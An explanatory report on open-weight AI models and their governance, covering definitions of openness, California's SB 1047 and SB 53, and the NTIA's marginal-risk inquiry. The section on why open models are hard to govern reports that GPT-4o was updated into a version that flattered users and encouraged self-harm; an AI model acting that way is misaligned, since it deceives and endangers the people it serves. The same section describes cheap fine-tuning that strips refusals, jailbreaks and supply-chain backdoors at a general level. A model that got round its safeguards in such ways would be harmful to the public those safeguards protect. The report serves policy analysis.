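# AI developers, policymakers and the safety governance of open models

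## Open models, their developers and the people who write the rules

An open model is an artificial intelligence model that anyone can download, run on their own machines and change. Technology companies, start-ups and research institutes publish such models, most of which produce text, computer code or images. According to *AI Openness* (2025), a primer for policymakers from the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), open models made up about 55 per cent of the general-purpose models that cloud companies offered commercially in April 2025.

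Lawmakers and regulators now have to decide what duties come with publishing a model and who bears them. These decisions depend on what developers tell them, and developers have to work out what the rules require. Much of the trouble between the two groups starts with a few words, especially "open".

### Weights, fine-tuning and degrees of access

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. A training algorithm sets their values by running the model on enormous amounts of text, comparing its predictions with the actual text, and adjusting the weights to make the next prediction slightly better.

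To run the finished model, a computer needs the weights, a description of how they fit together (the architecture) and a program that does the arithmetic (inference code). The OECD points out that other engineers can write their own inference code or have a chatbot write it. The weights are much harder to replace, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit. Once the weights exist, copying the file costs almost nothing.

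Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a smaller set of data. This adjusts the model's existing weights at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, or a university might adapt one to a language the training data barely covered. The same procedure can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

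Developers differ in how much of this they release. Bengio and colleagues arrange the options on a scale. The version shown here omits the lowest level (models that no outsider can use) and has newer examples at the open end.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| Access through an API (a channel for other software) | Build the model into other products | Anthropic's Claude |
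| Fine-tuning through an API | Adapt the model without receiving its weights | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model | OpenAI's gpt-oss |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Study the training as well, and use the model within the licence | BigScience's BLOOM |
| Full release | Do all of this for any purpose | Ai2's Olmicro |

People usually call the first three levels "closed". At the other end, *Introducing Olmicro*, a post published on 30 November 2026 by the non-profit research institute Ai2, presents five small models with their training code, evaluations and snapshots of the weights taken during training. The largest has 2.7 billion parameters (roughly, weights), compared with about 120 billion for gpt-oss-120b.

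### What "open source" means

Companies often call any downloadable model "open source". The phrase comes from software, where it has had a settled meaning since 1998. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains that meaning, published a definition for AI in October 2024. Under this definition, an open-source AI system gives people four freedoms: to use it for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes.

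Recipients can't fully exercise those freedoms without the right materials, so OSI also requires the developer to supply the weights and other parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". Weights alone therefore never qualify. The developer may keep the training data private where it cannot lawfully share them. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, when volunteers tested the definition on existing models, Ai2's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. BLOOM would probably have passed under a different licence.

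Some critics found the definition's data requirements too weak, and others found them too strict. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, objected that for a neural network "the training data is the source code", so a definition that allows secret data makes no sense. OSI answers that developers do not necessarily go back to the data when they modify a trained model, and that a stricter rule would shut open-source AI out of fields such as medicine. The OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for open-source offices within organisations, noted the opposite complaint, that people have made thousands of variants of Llama without any training code and no top commercial release meets the definition. The two objections fit different purposes, because the weights are enough to change how a model behaves, but a researcher may well need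 the data to find out why it behaves as it does.

The OECD primer treats openness as a spectrum rather than a yes-or-no question. It argues that "source code" could mean the code that trains a model or the code that runs it, and that weights are neither, since they are the product of training. It borrows a checklist from the Linux Foundation, which lists 17 components of a complete release and sorts models into three classes by how many of them are public. The primer uses the term "open-weight" in its own analysis and does not cover licences.

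The primer also contains a slip that shows how easily the two communities lose track of each other. It calls the OSI definition a draft and says that a Linux Foundation definition, unlike OSI's, entails sharing information about a model's components. OSI had finished its definition ten months earlier, and the final version required sharing that information.

Supporters of a sharp line between what is and is not open source have practical reasons. OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* warned that blurring the line "would disrupt the open innovation cycle". A firm that sees software labelled "open source" knows what it may do with it, but a label that allows for degrees of openness does not give that assurance. A law that grants an exemption also needs a line, and the EU's AI Act draws its own.

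In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, endorsed a compromise that keeps the spectrum but puts names on it:

- "Weights Available": the weights are free to download, but the licence restricts their use.
- "Open Weights": the same release under a true open-source licence.
- "Open Source AI": the developer adds the training code and the training data, and may replace data with a description only where sharing is legally or technically impossible.
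- "Open Source AI with Open Data": no such exceptions.

OSI staff spent three months helping to draft the non-binding text. Applying the labels shows that a single scale hides differences between models. BLOOM's makers published their data and code, but BLOOM would still rank lowest, alongside Llama, because its licence limits use. New terms are still appearing. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) proposes replacing "open source AI" with "open spectrum AI".

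None of these schemes measures how dangerous a model is. OSI calls the responsible development and use of AI "a separate conversation", and a very small model can be fully open while a far more capable one is released with little more than its weights. Publishing the weights is the step that matters for safety, because other people can then run and alter the model. "Open-weight" is the right term for any model whose weights have been published. "Open-source" fits the smaller group whose developers also supply the other parts under a free licence, and "open model" covers both.

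### Why open models are hard to govern

A company that runs a closed model uses filters to screen what users type and check the model's answers before they are sent, and its staff can suspend accounts. These safeguards are not part of the model's weights. A developer can publish its filters alongside an open model, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that switching them off is trivial for anyone who has the model.

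Safeguards inside the model are harder to remove, but a determined person can still remove them. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and further training can undo those refusals. Thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned for this purpose already circulate. Casper and colleagues think an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to defeat even a defence that holds through thousands of steps of further training. Fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can also bring out harmful behaviour. The gravest documented misuse is the creation of synthetic child sexual abuse images, for which altered open models have become the most common tools.

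Developers cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Websites that host models can take one down, and Bengio and colleagues judge that this stops many casual bad actors, but existing copies still work and anyone can upload them elsewhere. A developer can also publish a corrected version, but cannot make anyone install it.

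The developer of an open model receives no data when someone runs it on a private computer. Requests to a closed model, by contrast, pass through its operator's servers, where the operator can check who the customers are and look for signs of misuse. Researchers who want to know how far an open model has spread, or what people do with it, have to infer this from download counts and whatever users choose to publish.

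Open models also pass from group to group. One trains a model, another fine-tunes it, a third merges it with another model, and a fourth builds a product on the result, often each in a different country. Any of them can introduce a flaw or a backdoor, and the more groups are involved, the harder it is to establish who caused a given harm.

Closed models have some of these problems too. Users find prompts that bypass their safeguards ("jailbreaks"), researchers have broken safeguards through fine-tuning services, and thieves could steal the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. The larger difference is that after a failure, the operator of a closed model can patch, restrict or withdraw it for everyone at once.

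### What openness gives in return

The benefits of open models also come from the lack of a central controller. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, outside researchers could do safety research on a system close to the best then available without asking anyone's permission. Researchers can do deeper work when developers release training materials too. In September 2026 Ai2 described how Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, had used Ai2's openly published training materials to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test fixes, which it could not have done with the weights alone. Access does not guarantee scrutiny, however, and Bengio and colleagues say only that it makes flaws more likely to be found.

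A hospital or ministry that runs an open model on its own computers can keep its records private, because it does not have to send them to another company. It also keeps the model if a supplier raises prices or closes.

The economic case for open models rests partly on price. *Benefits of AI openness*, an OECD discussion paper for the G7's 2026 meeting, reports that open models reach about 90 per cent of the performance of closed models at launch, often at a much lower price, according to Digital Watch's summary, *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*. Start-ups and public bodies can build on open models without paying to train their own from scratch, and sellers of closed models face more competition. The OECD paper also reports a correlation between open-source AI activity and economic growth across 33 countries. This evidence is weaker because it measures openness by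 contributions to the code-sharing site GitHub, and richer or faster-growing economies may simply employ more programmers. The paper left risks for later research. An earlier OECD primer notes that the benefits of openness often depend on having computing power, data and skilled staff.

As the gap between open and closed models narrows, both the benefits and the risks of open release grow, because a better open model is more useful to a small clinic and also to a criminal. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models lead by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. There is a separate dispute over a release's "marginal risk", which is how much it adds to dangers that already exist.

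### Who knows what, and who can act

Seven kinds of actor regularly take part in arguments over open models. Describing each by its incentives is a simplification, since organisations have mixed motives, but it helps explain why they so often talk past one another.

| Actor | Knows best | Controls | Usual rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained and tested the model | The release decision, the licence, the documentation | Adoption, reputation, sales of related services |
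| Modifier | What it changed, and why | Its own version | A model that suits its purpose, good or bad |
| Hosting platform | What people upload and download | Listing and removal on its own site | A large catalogue and many users |
| Deployer | How its customers use the product | Filters, monitoring and access within the product | A working product at low cost |
| Legislator | What voters, companies and experts report | Definitions, duties and exemptions | Visible action, and no blame for disasters or lost industries |
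| Regulator | What companies file and complainants allege | Guidance, investigations and penalties | Rules that it can apply consistently and defend in court |
| Government evaluator | Testing methods, sometimes secret intelligence on threats | Its own tests and advice | Accurate warnings, continued access to developers |

The same party rarely has both knowledge of an open model and control over it. The developer knows the most about the model and fully controls it until release, but afterwards has little knowledge of what others build with it and little control over them. A deployer sees how the model is used, but only by its own customers. Casper and colleagues report that hosting platforms such as Hugging Face, which seem a natural place to check models, can struggle to find the ones that break their rules because they host so many. Government evaluators may have classified information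 about threats that would change how a developer interprets its own test results, but the developer has no access to it.

One organisation can also fill several roles, as Google and Microsoft do by developing models and hosting other companies' models. The meaning of "provider" also differs between documents. The OECD uses it for the cloud company that hosts a model, whereas in EU law it covers the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. A developer that reads one text with the other's definition in mind could easily conclude that a duty belongs to somebody else. The companies are also spread across countries, so no national regulator could reach the whole chain. In May 2025, the OECD's database held models from developers in 14 countries, offered by 51 cloud companies based in 11.

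*Beyond the Binary* (2026) surveyed developers and jurisdictions, including the EU, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, and found large differences in safety practice and no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a capable model is fit for open release. Bengio and colleagues write that it remains unclear who should be held responsible for the harm when someone modifies an open model for a bad purpose.

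The same three questions apply to each encounter between developers and policymakers, whether it is a law, a model release or a technical workshop.

1. What did each side mean by its words? A promise to protect "open source" can cover a handful of research models or every set of weights on the internet.
2. What evidence did they share? A developer may have test results that no official has seen, and an official may fear a threat that no developer has tested for.
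3. Who could act after release? A duty to withdraw, monitor or repair a model achieves something only if it falls on an actor that still has the means to do so.

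## California's SB 1047 and the dispute over shutting models down

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced a bill to make developers of the most expensive AI models test them for catastrophic dangers and be able to shut them down. California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) by a wide margin in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The shutdown requirement alarmed people who publish and use open models, because they thought it covered weights that other people had already downloaded. Legislators rewrote the clause three times, but the fear persisted even after the wording that had caused it was changed.

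### Which models the bill covered

The first version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and any others likely to perform about as well. It set no minimum cost, so a start-up that later matched that performance cheaply would have had the same duties as a large company. By June, the bill covered a model only if the computing power used to train it also cost more than $100 million at market prices. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated in its analysis of the bill that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of 10^26 operations, so the bill was aimed at models that nobody was yet known to have built.

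Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model and taken on all of a developer's duties. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that this rule applied only if the starting model was already above 10^26 operations. A company could have put any amount of fine-tuning into a smaller model without triggering it.

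In a letter to Wiener, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrongly warned that at least three existing models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold. It compared those models' entire training with a limit on the further training of much larger ones. The firm was right that the rule then had no minimum cost. The $10 million minimum came later, and according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener cited it as a response to the open-source community.

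The committee's staff saw a more serious problem in the fine-tuning threshold, because the original developer stayed responsible for a modified model until the modifier reached it. OpenAI had reported that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (pieces of text), were enough to start changing a model's behaviour. According to leaked figures, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. The original developer would have had to vouch for modifications ranging from a few dozen examples to nearly a third of the original training, and the staff doubted that anyone could. They proposed letting a state agency adjust the thresholds from 2027.

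The final bill also applied the $10 million floor to its definition of a "covered model derivative", so under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for less than that was not a derivative. Cheap fine-tuning is the usual way to remove a model's refusals. A court might have rejected the literal reading, since the bill also required developers to test for the removal of safeguards, but the drafting was poor on the point that matters most for open weights.

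### What "full shutdown" meant

SB 1047 required a developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training a covered model. The scope of this requirement depended on how the bill defined "full shutdown".

| Version | What had to stop | Consequence for downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | The model and "all copies and derivative models" on computers in the control of "a person" | Could be read to include every copy anywhere |
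| Early June | Copies held by the original developer or a computing-cluster operator, with an exception for certain standard licences | Probably outside the duty, but hard to tell |
| Mid-June, proposed by the committee | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Outside, because a copy counted as a derivative, though "a covered model" had no such limit |
| Final, August | Training, and models and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Outside, unless the developer still controlled them |

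The early criticism of the shutdown clause had a sound basis. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and universities, responded to an early version of the bill in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. It read the clause as requiring developers to halt a model and everything derived from it. Developers lose control of a model once others download it, the coalition noted, and it asked how an open release could comply. It also proposed limiting developers' obligations to cases where they had control, and legislators did this for the shutdown duty.

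Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model instead of into the model itself. In practice, a company would need to be able to stop its own servers. The committee assured open-source users that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

Seven weeks later Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Wiener that the bill would make developers add kill switches that worked "at any time". In the letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, she argued that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model its developer could turn off. But companies already build products on closed models that their operators can turn off. Her argument would have been stronger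 against a switch built into open weights, because people often choose open models to avoid depending on a supplier. Wiener answered in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession, "for example, after it has been open-sourced".

He was right about ordinary downloads, but the text left some other cases unclear. The first draft listed "custody, control, or possession" separately, while the final version used only "controlled" and did not define it. A developer may control a copy on rented servers without possessing it. Some licences also let a developer end a user's right to run a model, and the bill did not settle whether that power amounted to control.

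SB 1047 also gave cloud companies a shutdown duty. The full text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) required a computing-cluster operator to be able to cut off resources that a customer used "to train or operate models", if the customer was using enough computing power to train a covered model. A cloud provider could therefore have been able to shut down an open model that a large firm ran on its servers, but not a copy that a hobbyist ran at home.

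### The duties that mattered more for open models

The rules on release were a bigger obstacle to open weights than the shutdown clause. A developer could not make a covered model available if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage, and other harms of similar gravity. The developer also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place before release, and had to account for later modification of the model in its tests.

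The operator of a closed model could have met these duties partly with filters and account checks, and corrected mistakes later, but the developer of an open model would have had to be confident before release that the model would be acceptable even after strangers altered it. The exemption from shutting down other people's copies did not ease this burden, because the developer still could not correct mistakes in those copies.

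Liability was narrower than many opponents feared. Only the state attorney general could sue under the bill's enforcement section. Fines for developers were limited mainly to violations that caused death, injury or loss of property, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, or slightly more than $10 million and $30 million for a model just above the cost threshold. A court could also award damages. The definition of critical harm included a limited version of the marginal-risk test, excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

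Start-ups organised by the investor Y Combinator claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener called this "categorically false", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Earlier versions of the bill did threaten criminal penalties, but for lying in a sworn safety certificate. Legislators later removed those penalties, according to supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*.

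### The case for the bill, the case against it and the veto

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill. Wiener mainly argued that the largest developers had already promised governments that they would test for catastrophic risks, and that the public should not have to rely on unenforceable promises. He pointed to warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic that their own models might eventually help people build biological or chemical weapons. Congress had passed little technology legislation, and he did not want to wait for settled testing standards because that could mean never legislating. The bill required no government licence and did not apply to most developers.

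Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that make or host open software and models, supported safety rules but wanted responsibility to fall on whoever could prevent a harm. They argued that the maker of a word processor can't promise that nobody will write a ransom note with it. They objected to a duty to give "reasonable assurance" about derivatives because the bill defined the phrase only by what it did not mean. They also found the bill's definition of an open-source model too narrow, because many developers release models with legal or technical limits. The final text replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, and dropped the definition of open source.

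One weakness of the word-processor comparison is that the bill counted a critical harm only if a model had caused or materially enabled it, whereas a word processor adds almost nothing to a blackmailer's abilities. The developers' objection about testing was stronger. Lofgren also stressed that developers had no standard evaluations for showing that a model was safe enough. A duty of reasonable care is hard to plan around when nobody agrees on what careful testing looks like, and tests of an open model have to anticipate other people's changes.

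In his official reasons for the veto, Newsom (2024) mentioned neither open models nor the shutdown clause. He objected to using size as the measure of danger, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous and the bill could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether anyone used it in a high-risk setting. The first criticism suggests covering more models, while the second suggests regulating uses. A rule about uses would suit developers of open models, because most of the compliance work would pass to deployers, but it would not reach someone who runs an altered model in secret.

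On the day of the veto, the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) said the shutdown duty applied to models that companies "directly control". Michigan Public (2024) left out that limit and said the bill required a "kill switch". Legislators had spent months narrowing the clause, but the phrase "kill switch" spread more widely than "controlled by a developer". Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, had said earlier in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that developers of open models could not make sure an off switch was effective.

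### How users of open models saw it

The same reading took hold on r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run and modify open models on their own machines. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) collected forum posts from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort them by topic, and closely examined 134 much-discussed posts and 2,270 comments.

Members disagreed about what openness is. Some wanted the data and code as well as the weights, so that people could rebuild a model. Others reasoned from traditional software licences that open inference code was enough, and that weights were like a program's icons, which users could supply themselves. A more pragmatic group cared about what a release let them do. They could not afford to retrain a large model, so they valued the weights most, and one member called the source of a language model "economically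 useless". Schneier takes nearly the opposite view, that a definition of open source makes no sense without the training data.

Forum members described SB 1047 as imposing "kill switch" mandates that could not work with open distribution. Critics on the forum also suspected regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to keep out competitors, with "safety" as the pretext. The record of SB 1047 only partly supports that suspicion. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle the risks the bill addressed, and the trade associations TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. It is more plausible that the fixed costs of compliance favor large firms, which can bear them more easily, whether or not anyone intends that result.

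The members in the sample worried little about misuse. They thought that bad actors would exist whether or not models were available, and that restrictions would push downloads from trusted sites to unsafe file-sharing networks. Even if both points are true, a more capable model might still help more bad actors succeed. Some members also thought companies published weights partly to forestall regulation, because "enforcement becomes pointless" once copies are everywhere. A legislator who accepted that reasoning would have a strong motive to regulate models before release, the stage open-model developers most want left unregulated.

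These findings show which arguments circulated, but not how common each was. One researcher did all the coding, although colleagues discussed it in meetings. The selection favoured posts with many comments, which may be more contentious. The paper also reports a second sample size, 124 posts and 14,813 comments. The main limitation is that it covers a single forum, whose members mostly use and modify models, so its findings can't be taken to represent the companies that train them.

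Evidence about legislators' technical knowledge is thinner and mostly comes from their own documents. In a later letter, the House Science Committee Democrats cited fifteen hearings since 2019 that focused heavily on AI risks, along with constant staff contact with experts, including open-source developers. This self-description measures activity more than understanding. Lofgren had that experience and still described the shutdown duty without mentioning its limit. The California committee's analysis is better evidence because it shows the staff's work. They saw that fine-tuning could change a model with a tiny fraction of its original training, which many of the bill's critics never mentioned. But they acknowledged that their figure for GPT-4 came from a leak posted on Twitter, because OpenAI had not published the number.

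### What replaced the bill

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to advise on new rules. Fortune (2024) noted that Li had an AI start-up and had vocally opposed SB 1047. heise online's *Godmother of AI worries about Californian AI law* summarises her objection that developers would contribute less to programs that someone else could switch off.

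*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in June 2025, was more favourable to regulation than her opposition might have suggested. It endorsed no particular bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies should publish information about their safety practices and others should be able to check it. It also called for protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and for a system for reporting harmful incidents. The report argued that policymakers should use modelling and simulations as well as observed harms. This answers the complaint that catastrophic risks are hypothetical, since waiting to observe such harm would defeat the purpose of preventing it.

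Bommasani and colleagues called thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and wanted governments to be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. Their examples of frontier models show why, since they include two open models, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, that needed far less computing power than SB 1047's threshold.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It does not require developers to be able to shut down their models, and it does not ban risky releases. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning by the developer, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a report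 that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

SB 53 has no general exemption for open models, but its wording fits them better. "Deploying" a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights triggers the same report as opening a paid service. A company's framework has to explain how it secures only its unreleased weights, so the law doesn't require secrecy for weights the company plans to publish. Incident reporting fits less well, because the developer of an open model may never learn about incidents on other people's computers. Members of the public can also report incidents, which may partly fill this gap. Models from small institutes such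 as Ai2 fall far below the compute threshold, as do R1 and QwQ-32B. Newsom signed a law that relies on the kind of threshold he had criticised a year earlier, although it requires much less of the companies above it.

The first public dispute under SB 53 concerned a closed model. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards it had promised in its own framework. OpenAI said it had complied. The law gives published promises legal force, so a company might prefer to promise little. The state's first annual summary of incident reports is not due until 2027, so outsiders can't yet judge how well the reporting works.

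New York followed a similar course. In June 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which included a ban, similar to SB 1047's, on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The final law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

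## The US inquiry into open weights and the measurement of added risk

While California's legislators were rewriting SB 1047, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) was studying whether publishing a model's weights leaves the public less safe than it would otherwise be. The NTIA is part of the Commerce Department and advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden had directed the department to consult the public about models with widely available weights and recommend a policy.

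The order covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously threaten security or public health, for instance by making it much easier for non-experts to build weapons. On 26 February 2024, NTIA (2024) published a request for comment from companies, academics, civil society groups and others. The agency received 332 replies and held two public events.

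The resulting report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), came out that July. Its main text seldom names the commenters or counts how many held each view. Commenters generally agreed that NTIA should ask how much open weights add to existing risks. Some argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software.

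NTIA considered three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them while preparing to act, and leaving them alone or actively promoting them. It chose monitoring. It concluded that the evidence could not show that restrictions were warranted, or that they never would be. A ban would slow safety research, might drive talent abroad, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing comparable models. It would also cut off the supply of evidence. But under a hands-off policy, the government would struggle to see dangers developing.

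### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA proposed a three-step cycle. In the first step, the government would collect evidence by supporting research, standardising audits and, where appropriate, making them compulsory. It would also audit some closed models, since open models tend to reach the same abilities within months or years. For each risk, it would keep a list of indicators, their thresholds and possible responses.

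Second, officials would compare the indicators with the thresholds and track what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. A restriction works best in that interval, before anyone has published weights with that ability.

Third, the government would act if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. It could restrict weights, but NTIA thought other measures would often be more effective, such as controls on physical materials or better moderation on the websites where people spread harmful content.

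An appendix gives an example in which AI helps someone make a weapon. Its two indicators are how much training that person would still need, from a doctorate down to none, and how hard the materials are to buy. If someone with a master's degree could make the weapon with legally unrestricted materials from a specialist supplier, officials would consider restricting either the relevant models or the materials. If the person needed a doctorate and the materials were heavily regulated, officials would do nothing. NTIA offered the example to illustrate the method and left the real thresholds to specialists.

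The government has carried out parts of this plan. NTIA admitted in 2024 that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of the risks, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. But the testing body NTIA had counted on survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which now does some of the evaluating. In 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and judged that it probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the best closed US models. In a September assessment, CAISI ranked the next version, GLM-5.3, first among open models on cyber, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.

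The third step has produced less. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk, but as of August 2026 it did not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. NTIA's table of thresholds and responses seems to have remained an illustration. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) notes that Washington debated a ban during the summer and declined it. Policymakers apparently had no agreed threshold for judging any particular model.

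### Marginal risk and its baselines

The idea that commenters agreed on came largely from researchers at Stanford and Princeton. A Stanford policy brief had urged people to consider the "marginal risk" of open models relative to closed models or pre-existing technologies, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed the idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Their definition, which excludes accidents, is the extent to which open models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse beyond what closed models or existing technologies such as web search already make possible.

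In symbols, let H be the harm one would expect over some period, such as a year. Then:

marginal risk of a release = H(with the release) − H(baseline)

Estimates of added risk depend on the baseline. NTIA used three and counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded all of them: the risk from similar models with closed weights, the risk from smaller AI models and other technologies, and, where officials were considering a restriction on weights, the risk from open models already published.

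An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. In it, a country suffers a certain kind of serious cyberattack, and a developer is about to publish a new open model that can do everything earlier open models can. The last figure below would therefore be the same if those earlier models had never existed.

| Situation (all figures invented) | Expected attacks per year |
|---|---|
| No AI models | 100 |
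| Closed models only | 110 |
| Closed models and earlier open models | 118 |
| Closed models, earlier open models and the new model | 121 |

- **Absolute risk** after the release is 121 attacks a year.
- **Risk added to closed models** is 121 − 110 = 11 attacks.
- **Risk added to earlier open models** is 121 − 118 = 3 attacks.

Investigators might also find that attackers had used the new model in 40 of the 121 attacks. The headlines would use that number, but 37 of those attacks would have happened anyway with other tools. An opponent of the release could truthfully quote 121, 40 or 11, and the model's developer could just as truthfully quote 3.

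The relevant figure depends on who is deciding and what they are deciding. A developer choosing whether to publish this one model can prevent only three attacks by withholding it, because the earlier models are already public. OpenAI relied on this kind of comparison when it released gpt-oss. A legislator writing a rule for all future releases has to add up the risk from all of them, and the total can be much larger than the risk added by any single release.

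Suppose ten developers publish models one after another, and each model adds three attacks a year to the previous total. Attacks rise from 118 to 148 a year, an increase of about a quarter. Each developer can truthfully report an increase of three, so all ten releases would pass a rule that allowed up to five per release. The same rule would block a single developer who waited and then published a model as capable as the tenth, because that release would add 30 at once. Testing each release against the latest open model therefore favors developers who release often and in small steps.

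One remedy is to fix the baseline at a set date and limit the total increase in risk after it. This catches risk that accumulates across releases, but it is harsh on the last developer. If ten models each add three attacks, blocking the tenth prevents only three, yet its developer is held responsible for all 30. A fixed baseline also goes out of date as closed models and defences improve. Regulators could report both the increase from each release, to judge that release, and the total increase, to decide whether the general policy still makes sense.

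NTIA also warned against using comparisons between open models and the alternatives to justify distributing an unsafe model merely because equally unsafe ones exist. Risk can change after the comparison. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1. Its stronger reasoning made misuse more practical wherever its safeguards failed, and other people could weaken those safeguards further by fine-tuning the model. The framework recommends deciding in advance how much change should trigger a new evaluation.

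### Where researchers have found added harm

To make disputes about marginal risk more precise, Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps:

1. Specify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Present evidence of what open models add.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
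6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found that six had left the analysis incomplete, usually because they lacked a comparison. For instance, researchers had shown that language models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information was already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues said that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but that it cannot establish an increase in risk by itself.

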